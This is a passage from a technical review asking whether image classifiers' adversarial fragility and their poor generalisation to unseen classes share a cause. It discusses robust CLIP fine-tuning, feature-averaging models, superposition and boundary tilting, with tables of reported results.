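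| Bias attack, 10 steps | 0.2 | 6.5% | 2.7% |

With the original penalty, the standard attack seemed to stop the model recognising seen classes at all. Part of this effect was a shift in bias towards the unseen classes, and a smaller penalty recovered more than a third of the seen-class accuracy.

The remaining accuracy on unseen classes was also unreliable. Peng and colleagues designed a "bias attack" that increases the difference between an image's average similarity to seen classes and its average similarity to unseen ones. No choice of penalty restored much accuracy after this attack. For ZeroMamba, another of the three methods, the penalty recovered little accuracy even after the standard attack.

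The researchers also attacked the predicted attributes directly. For ReZSL, the third method, ten steps of the attack raised the average squared error on the animal dataset from 0.016 to 0.044 for unseen classes and from 0.011 to 0.044 for seen ones. An attacker can therefore disrupt the attributes that allow the classifier to recognise new classes, and can disrupt the attributes of familiar animals about as easily.

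### Robust fine-tuning of CLIP

Adversarial training can make CLIP more robust, and some of this robustness extends to classes not used in that training. In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP to match adversarial images with the written names of their classes. Their method, later known as TeCoA, raised accuracy under attack by an average of more than 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

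This is evidence that robustness does not depend entirely on one list of classes. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) supports the same conclusion with a different method, which trains an image network on adversarial examples and uses written descriptions of the classes as fixed targets. Related classes have similar descriptions, which helps the network recognise new classes. The network also stayed robust on these new classes.

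But fine-tuning on class labels also damages some of CLIP's general abilities. Xing and colleagues point out that fine-tuning gives every picture of a dog the same target, such as "a photo of a dog", whereas CLIP originally learned from a separate caption for each picture. The model may therefore lose detail within classes, as it does in supervision collapse.

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures. It compares CLIP with networks that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet, some with TeCoA, which needs labels, and others with FARE, a method from *Robust CLIP* (2024) that doesn't. The number after each name in the table is the largest change allowed to each colour value during fine-tuning, in levels out of 255. The attacks in the table could change each value by up to 4 levels.

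| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A, attacked | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 58.0% |
| TeCoA, 2 | 80.1% | 35.7% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 40.3% |
| FARE, 2 | 74.5% | 17.4% | 40.6% | 1.2% | 53.6% |
| TeCoA, 4 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| FARE, 4 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% | 2.6% | 45.9% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% | 21.6% | 68.4% |

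ImageNet-A contains difficult photographs of ImageNet classes, and the last column gives the share of photographs that the network matched to the correct caption. The CLIP network in the table takes slightly larger images than the TeCoA and FARE networks, but this makes little difference to the pattern.

TeCoA with a limit of 2 raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures and lowered it on almost every other dataset. The network became more robust but its abilities became narrower, which is the opposite of what we would expect if robustness and generalisation had a shared cause. FARE preserved much more of the ability to match captions at the same limit, so TeCoA's use of labels probably causes some of the damage.

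Class overfitting cannot explain all of the damage, because TeCoA's accuracy fell by more than half even on unaltered pictures from ImageNet-A, which uses the same classes as ImageNet. The fine-tuned networks seem to have adapted to ImageNet's kind of photograph as well as to its labels. Wang and colleagues likewise suspect that brief fine-tuning on a relatively small dataset leads to overfitting.

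### Broader adversarial training

If narrow training data cause the trade-off, broader data should reduce it. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on adversarial versions of a million web images, each with its own caption, and penalised large changes to the features. On their 14 datasets, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.05% to about 38%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 62% to 56%. The results improved steadily as they used more web images.

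*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also replaces class labels with richer information, taken from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Its method improved average accuracy under attack by about 12% over TeCoA and a related method when each colour value could change by 2 levels, and by about 6.5% at 4 levels. It also lost less accuracy on unaltered images.

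Wang and colleagues used adversarial training from the beginning. Their network, ΔCLIP, learned from adversarial versions of about a billion captioned web images. Without fine-tuning on ImageNet, it reached 74.8% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 60.0% under attack. It also matched images to captions better than CLIP.

The difference was especially large on a dataset of car models, where ΔCLIP's accuracy under attack was about 70 points higher than that of the networks fine-tuned on ImageNet. ImageNet has only a few broad classes of car, so robustness learned from it seems to have extended poorly to specific car models. ΔCLIP's training images probably included many of these cars.

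ΔCLIP shows that broad recognition and robustness can coexist, but not that either one produces the other. It is larger than the CLIP network in the table and was trained on different images, some with computer-written captions. Comparing it with an ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same data, would show what adversarial training contributed. For instance, adversarial training may have little to do with ΔCLIP's lower score on ImageNet-A, since an undefended CLIP-type network trained on a different web collection scored almost the same (46.5%).

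### Using images from other classes

A more direct way to reduce a bias towards the training classes is to show the network images from outside those classes. In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) added images from unrelated datasets to adversarial training and gave each one equal target probabilities for all the training classes. This discourages the network from using features that also occur in unrelated images, and it improved robustness.

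The result fits the idea that some fragile features are by-products of a narrow training set, but it does not show that the network's features now describe unseen classes better. The training rewards the network for giving the same output for every unrelated image, which could lower DBM without making the outputs more informative.

### Measuring both abilities in the same networks

Few researchers measure robustness and the response to unseen classes together. Spratling (2023) did so by applying one measure of performance to ordinary images, adversarial examples and images from unknown classes. Even networks trained with methods considered among the best for robustness made many mistakes on some kinds of image. However, the test for unknown classes measures only whether a network rejects the images, not how well it represents those classes.

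The results of all these experiments can be arranged by how well a network handles classes it was not specifically trained to recognise and how well it withstands attacks.

| | Fragile | More robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Better on new classes** | CLIP; the attribute-based classifiers that Peng and colleagues tested | ΔCLIP |
| **Worse on new classes** | Ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 with an L2 limit of 3, on sharp pictures of birds and food |

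Networks show all four combinations of strength and weakness in generalising to unseen classes and resisting adversarial attacks, so neither ability guarantees the other. "Strong" and "weak" are relative, though, and the networks also differ in size and training data. Strength in both has the least support, because the evidence for it comes from ΔCLIP, which was trained on very broad data combined with adversarial examples.

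## Could one cause explain both failures?

In a simple mathematical model, both failures can arise because the network learns the average of everything in a class instead of the separate things the class contains. Even in that model, fixing one failure only partly fixes the other. Other proposed explanations of fragility don't involve classes, and some predict that robust networks should handle unseen classes worse.

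### Dataset bias

Kotyan and colleagues define Dataset Bias as "a bias towards the classes and data distribution present in a dataset". They reason that a network can learn to separate any number of classes given enough training images, but that the separation holds only for those classes and that kind of image. It does not extend to unseen classes, because the objects are new, or to adversarial examples, because the perturbation changes the kind of image. On this view, researchers working on zero-shot learning and on adversarial examples are studying the same bias with different inputs.

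The definition combines two biases that could exist separately. A network might be tied to its list of classes but cope with many styles of image, or the reverse. If the first bias causes poor generalisation to unseen classes and the second causes adversarial fragility, the two failures have different causes, even though the definition gives both biases the same name.

The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the direction of a perturbation matters so much. Random noise moves an image away from the training data too, but networks tolerate far more of it than they do adversarial noise.

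If the hypothesis is right, reducing the bias should reduce both failures. One could test this by dividing a fixed number of training images among more and more classes, as Harun and colleagues did, and measuring both robustness and performance on unseen classes. If only one of them improved, that would count against the hypothesis.

CLIP is already a problem for this hypothesis, because it learned from very broad data and is still extremely fragile. A defender could reply that even 400 million image-text pairs leave some bias. But if every fragile network counts as biased simply because it is fragile, no result could refute the hypothesis. Testing it requires a measure of bias that does not depend on whether attacks succeed.

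### Learning one average per class

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi et al., 2023) traces fragility to the training procedure. In the paper's model, each class contains several clusters of images, or subclasses. The class "animal", for example, might contain clusters of cats, dogs and frogs. The cluster centres point in nearly perpendicular directions and lie far apart, so a robust classifier exists.

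Frei and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. They proved that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, produces a network that classifies new images accurately but fails under perturbations much smaller than the distance between clusters. Adding neurons does not prevent this failure. The damaging perturbation depends on the data rather than the particular image or network, so the theory also explains adversarial transfer.

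Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed a specific form for the fragile network. Let $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ be the centres of $K$ subclasses, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. The first $K_1$ are animals and the rest are objects. The averaged classifier is

$$F(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k \le K_1} \mu_k \cdot x\Big) - \sigma\Big(\sum_{k > K_1} \mu_k \cdot x\Big),$$

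where $\sigma(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A positive result means "animal". This classifier needs only two neurons, one for the average direction of the animals and one for that of the objects. Min and Vidal compare it with a classifier that has a separate neuron for each subclass and raises each response to a power $p$ of at least 2:

$$F^{(p)}(x) = \sum_{k \le K_1} \sigma(\mu_k \cdot x)^p - \sum_{k > K_1} \sigma(\mu_k \cdot x)^p$$

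Suppose there are 50 kinds of animal and 50 kinds of object, so $K = 100$. An image exactly at the centre of the cat cluster has value 1 along the cat direction and 0 along the others, so $F = 1$ and the answer is "animal".

An attacker can lower the image's value by 0.01 along each of the 50 animal directions and raise it by 0.01 along each of the 50 object directions. The animal total then falls from 1 to 0.5 and the object total rises from 0 to 0.5, so $F = 0$, and any further push in the same direction changes the answer to "object". The L2 size of this perturbation is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.01^2} = 0.1$. For $K$ subclasses the size is $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the averaged classifier becomes more fragile as the number of subclasses grows.

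The same perturbation has almost no effect on the second classifier. With $p = 2$, the cat neuron contributes $0.99^2 = 0.98$, and the 50 object neurons together contribute only $50 \times 0.01^2 = 0.005$. An attacker has to move the image halfway to an object cluster to change the answer. The centres are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so this takes a perturbation of about 0.71, the same as for a rule that chooses the nearest centre. This robustness depends on the power as well as the separate neurons. Without the power, the 50 weak responses would add up, and a perturbation of 0.14 would be enough.

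### Do real networks learn averages?

Min and Vidal proved how robust the two classifiers are, but only conjectured that training produces them. To test the conjecture, they trained networks of 2,000 neurons on artificial data with ten subclasses. Ordinary ReLU networks learned the class averages. Networks that used a power of 3 learned the individual centres and were much more robust.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, went further and proved that gradient descent finds the averaged solution in a similar model. The proof requires small starting weights and far more dimensions than subclasses. They also proved that the same procedure learns separate features if the training labels name the subclass instead of the broad class.

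They tested the effect of labels on real images with ResNet-18. One network learned only to tell odd digits from even ones. Another learned all ten digits, and they then combined its ten outputs into "odd" and "even". They did the same with CIFAR-10, dividing its ten classes into two groups of five. On both datasets, the network trained on ten labels was more accurate under attack.

Hui and colleagues' odd–even network also became worse at learning individual digits as its features collapsed. Broad labels therefore seem to contribute to both fragility and the loss of finer distinctions. This is some of the closest evidence for a shared cause, although the two groups used different networks and neither measured both effects.

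The evidence is limited because the finer classes in these experiments were parts of classes the network had already seen. Another limit is that networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, or on a thousand ImageNet classes, are still very fragile. Averaging over broad labels can explain only part of that fragility, unless each narrow class also contains many hidden subclasses.

Min and Vidal's results on real digits also match the theory only partly. Higher powers made networks more robust on the odd–even task, but the neurons did not learn individual digits. The features did vary in more independent directions, and Min and Vidal suspect this is why robustness improved. Higher powers also helped when the labels already named all ten digits, so they may improve robustness for reasons unrelated to merged subclasses.

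### Extending the model to unseen classes

None of these three groups used the model to study unseen classes, but the example with 100 subclasses easily extends to them. Suppose one new class lies halfway between cats and ships, and another lies halfway between dogs and trucks. Scaled to length 1, each has a value of 0.71 along one animal direction and 0.71 along one object direction.

The averaged network has only two features, the animal total and the object total. Both equal 0.71 for each new class, so no linear probe on these features could tell the classes apart. In the network with separate neurons, one new class activates the cat and ship neurons and the other activates the dog and truck neurons, so a probe could separate them perfectly. For classes like these, averaging causes both failures, and learning separate subclasses fixes them.

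Now suppose the two new classes point in directions perpendicular to all 100 known centres. Every neuron in both networks then outputs zero, so neither network can distinguish the new classes from each other.

| | Averaged features | Separate features |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation that changes the answer | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Can a probe separate two new mixtures of known subclasses? | No | Yes |
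| Can a probe separate two classes in new directions? | No | No |

Separate features make the network seven times as robust but do not help with classes in new directions. Generalisation can also improve without robustness. Suppose the averaged network gains an extra neuron for one of the new directions, and the final layer gives that neuron zero weight. A probe can then recognise the new class, but the network's answers stay the same for every image, so it is no more robust than before.

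How much a shared fix could help therefore depends on what the unseen classes are like. The panda in Kotyan and colleagues' example combines known features, those of a bear and a zebra. A class with parts or textures that appear in no training image is closer to the second case.

### Shortcuts and simplicity bias

Learning averages is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions even when the network could learn complex ones. Frei and colleagues describe proofs that certain two-layer networks become linear classifiers if the training data allow it. A simple solution may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without describing the object, such as the snow behind the polar bears in Dyballa and colleagues' example.

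Shortcuts readily explain poor results on unseen classes, but they explain adversarial fragility only if a small perturbation can change the shortcut. For example, an attacker can reverse a faint texture with a tiny perturbation, but removing snow from a photograph takes a large one.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives an example of a very simple feature that is robust. In its artificial images, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and was perfectly accurate on new images. To reach the classifier's decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which would leave a person unsure as well.

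Tanay and Griffin used the example to show that linear classifiers need not have adversarial examples. The same classifier could not distinguish two unseen classes that differed only in the left half, one with stripes and the other with spots. It has learned only what separates its two training classes, which is an extreme form of class overfitting, but it is still robust, so class overfitting does not always make a classifier fragile.

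### Excessive invariance

A network can also fail because it responds too little to a change in its input. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations. They blame this partly on cross-entropy, the standard training loss.

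This account predicts that a network will fail to distinguish two unseen classes if they differ only in content it ignores, because both classes get the same features. This mechanism resembles supervision collapse.

The prediction for attacks is more complicated, because an ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer but not the true class, while excessive invariance allows the opposite. For instance, a few added strokes might turn a 3 into an 8 while the network still answers "3".

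Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist perturbations within a size limit were more vulnerable to this second kind of error than undefended ones. Training a network to ignore all small changes also makes it ignore those that should change its prediction.

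If invariance is the main reason networks handle unseen classes badly, strong adversarial training should make the problem worse for classes that differ in fine detail. Salman and colleagues' results partly fit this prediction. A strongly robust ResNet-50 did worse than an ordinary one on sharp pictures of birds and food but better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so invariance cannot be the whole explanation.

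### Directions that serve both accuracy and attacks

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue that the same features that make networks accurate also make them fragile. For each class, they searched for the directions in image space along which the class boundary curves most. One direction for the CIFAR-10 class "frog" looked like a pattern of stray gashes. Adding or subtracting enough of this pattern made the network classify a picture of a bird as a frog.

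The researchers then kept only each image's components along chosen directions. In many cases, a fairly small number of the most curved directions preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. Perturbations from three standard attacks also lay mainly along the useful directions. An attack restricted to the less useful directions needed much larger perturbations.

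If a network classifies images using the same directions that adversarial attacks exploit, a defence that removes some of them should reduce accuracy and leave the network open to attack along the rest. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking ImageNet pictures and enlarging them again before giving them to AlexNet, an early deep network. They used perturbations made for the original network and then strengthened them.

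| Width after shrinking (pixels) | Accuracy, unaltered images | Answers changed, original perturbation | Answers changed, 10 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 33% | 98% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 36% | 96% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 42% | 88% |

Shrinking seems to be a good defence until the attacker increases the strength. Even at ten times the original strength, the perturbations averaged less than 2.5% of the images' L2 norm. Some of the changed answers probably come from blur rather than the attack, since the researchers compared them with the network's answers to the original sharp images.

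These experiments connect fragility with accuracy on seen classes, but they do not show whether the shared directions are useful for unseen classes. A researcher could test this by keeping only the most curved directions in pictures of unseen classes and checking whether a linear probe can still tell the classes apart. If it can, fragile directions may carry general information; otherwise, the result would support the class overfitting explanation.

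### Crowded representations

A network may need to represent more features than its representation has dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, must compute scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a last representation with 512 dimensions. A network can store the features along directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition.

The cost is interference between features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the network's reading of feature $j$ as

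$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where $h$ is the representation, $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its true strength. The sum is the interference. It usually stays small because few features are active in any one image, but an attacker can activate many at once. Suppose 50 unrelated features each have an overlap $v_j \cdot v_i$ of 0.1 with the target, and the attacker can change any feature by 0.2. Changing the target directly adds only 0.2 to its reading, but changing the other 50 adds another $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1$.

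Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that represented many classes in few dimensions. They calculated the most damaging perturbation from the arrangement of the features and compared it with the one that projected gradient descent found. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means the same direction and a random perturbation gives about 0. Adversarial transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their feature arrangements became more alike. Attacks on vision transformers trained on photographs also had the predicted structure. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for a network to be fragile.

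Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial fragility. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and controlled superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. More superposition generally made the networks more fragile, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

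Gorton and Lewis's evidence from full-sized networks is less direct, because researchers cannot yet control superposition in them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool trained to rebuild a representation from a few separate features at a time. It worked better on robust ResNet-18 networks than on ordinary ones, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But a representation that contained less information might also be easier to rebuild.

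Neither group tested unseen classes, but the theory suggests that superposition would make a network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks while helping it with unseen classes. Superposition lets a network keep more features, and extra features should help to describe new classes. Gorton and Lewis propose that reducing superposition lowers a network's capacity, which would explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy.

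The prediction changes if the number of dimensions varies instead of the number of features. Stevinson and colleagues report that weight decay, a common training method that keeps parameters small, can shrink a representation enough to cause superposition. Squeezing the same features into fewer dimensions increases interference and may erase features that would describe unseen classes. The tunnel effect involves similar compression in a network's later layers. A shrinking representation could therefore contribute to both failures, but testing this would require measuring both in the same networks.

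### Compact classes

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, attribute fragility to the way ordinary training arranges images in a network's hidden layers. Their alternative trains one layer at a time and adds a term to the loss that controls distances,

$$\left|\frac{d_{\text{between}}}{d_{\text{within}}} - \alpha\right|,$$

where $d_{\text{between}}$ measures the distances between images of different classes, $d_{\text{within}}$ measures those between images of the same class, and $\alpha$ is slightly above 1. On digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy fell more slowly under attack than in an ordinarily trained network. The attack was the single-step fast gradient sign method, so a stronger one might remove some of the advantage.

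Making seen classes compact could hurt generalisation to new ones. Kornblith and colleagues found that tighter clusters of seen classes made features less useful for other datasets. If compactness also makes networks robust, there is a trade-off between robustness and generalisation to unseen classes. However, the method of Ren and colleagues requires only mild compactness, which leaves plenty of variation within each class.

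The averaging model seems to contradict this account, because in that model a network becomes fragile by treating different subclasses alike. The two are compatible if robustness depends on which images the network groups together. Pulling pictures of cats towards one another could make a network more robust, while merging cats, dogs and frogs into a single "animal" direction makes it fragile.

### Fragility without class overfitting

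Some explanations of fragility do not involve the list of classes. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, argue that tiny changes add up in images with many pixels. Tanay and Griffin object that the classifier's normal response also grows with the number of pixels. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels across, giving each image 51 times as many pixels. The typical change needed to make a linear classifier misclassify 99% of the digits was still about 0.16 per pixel, so high dimension alone did not make the classifier more fragile.

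They propose boundary tilting instead. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a decision boundary can tilt along the second kind without affecting accuracy. Suppose one class lies at $u = 1$ and the other at $u = -1$, and both vary by at most 0.01 in a second direction, $v$. A classifier that uses the sign of $u + tv$ has its boundary at a distance of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

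from the centre of each class. With $t = 0$ the distance is 1, and with $t = 10$ it is about 0.1. Both classifiers are perfectly accurate, because the second term changes the score by at most 0.1 when $t = 10$.

The two classifiers use the same features, $u$ and $v$, and differ only in how they weight them. A linear probe for unseen classes would therefore work equally well with either, although one is ten times as robust as the other.

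In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, tilting came from overfitting to the training images. Stronger regularisation reduced it by discouraging the classifier from fitting accidental details. But they tested linear classifiers, and they note that adversarial changes to digits are much more visible than those that fool deep networks on photographs. Tilting may therefore be only part of the explanation for deep networks.

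Another account concerns network size. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes the law of robustness, a set of theorems about networks that fit their training data very closely. Under certain conditions, a network needs far more parameters to fit the data smoothly, so that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. For $n$ training images with $d$ pixels each, it needs on the order of $nd$ parameters or more, which for MNIST is 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million. A smaller network could be fragile however well it represents unseen classes. Even very large networks can end up fragile, as Frei and colleagues showed.

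The data can also limit robustness. Min and Vidal cite proofs that no robust classifier exists for certain data distributions. People easily recognise most adversarial images, which suggests that a classifier robust to small perturbations can exist for ordinary photographs.

Fragility can exist even before training. Frei and colleagues describe several proofs that small adversarial perturbations exist for certain networks with random weights. These networks have not been trained on any dataset, so Dataset Bias cannot be the cause of their fragility. Frei and colleagues caution that such proofs do not explain adversarial examples in trained networks, where a bias towards the training data could still add to the fragility.
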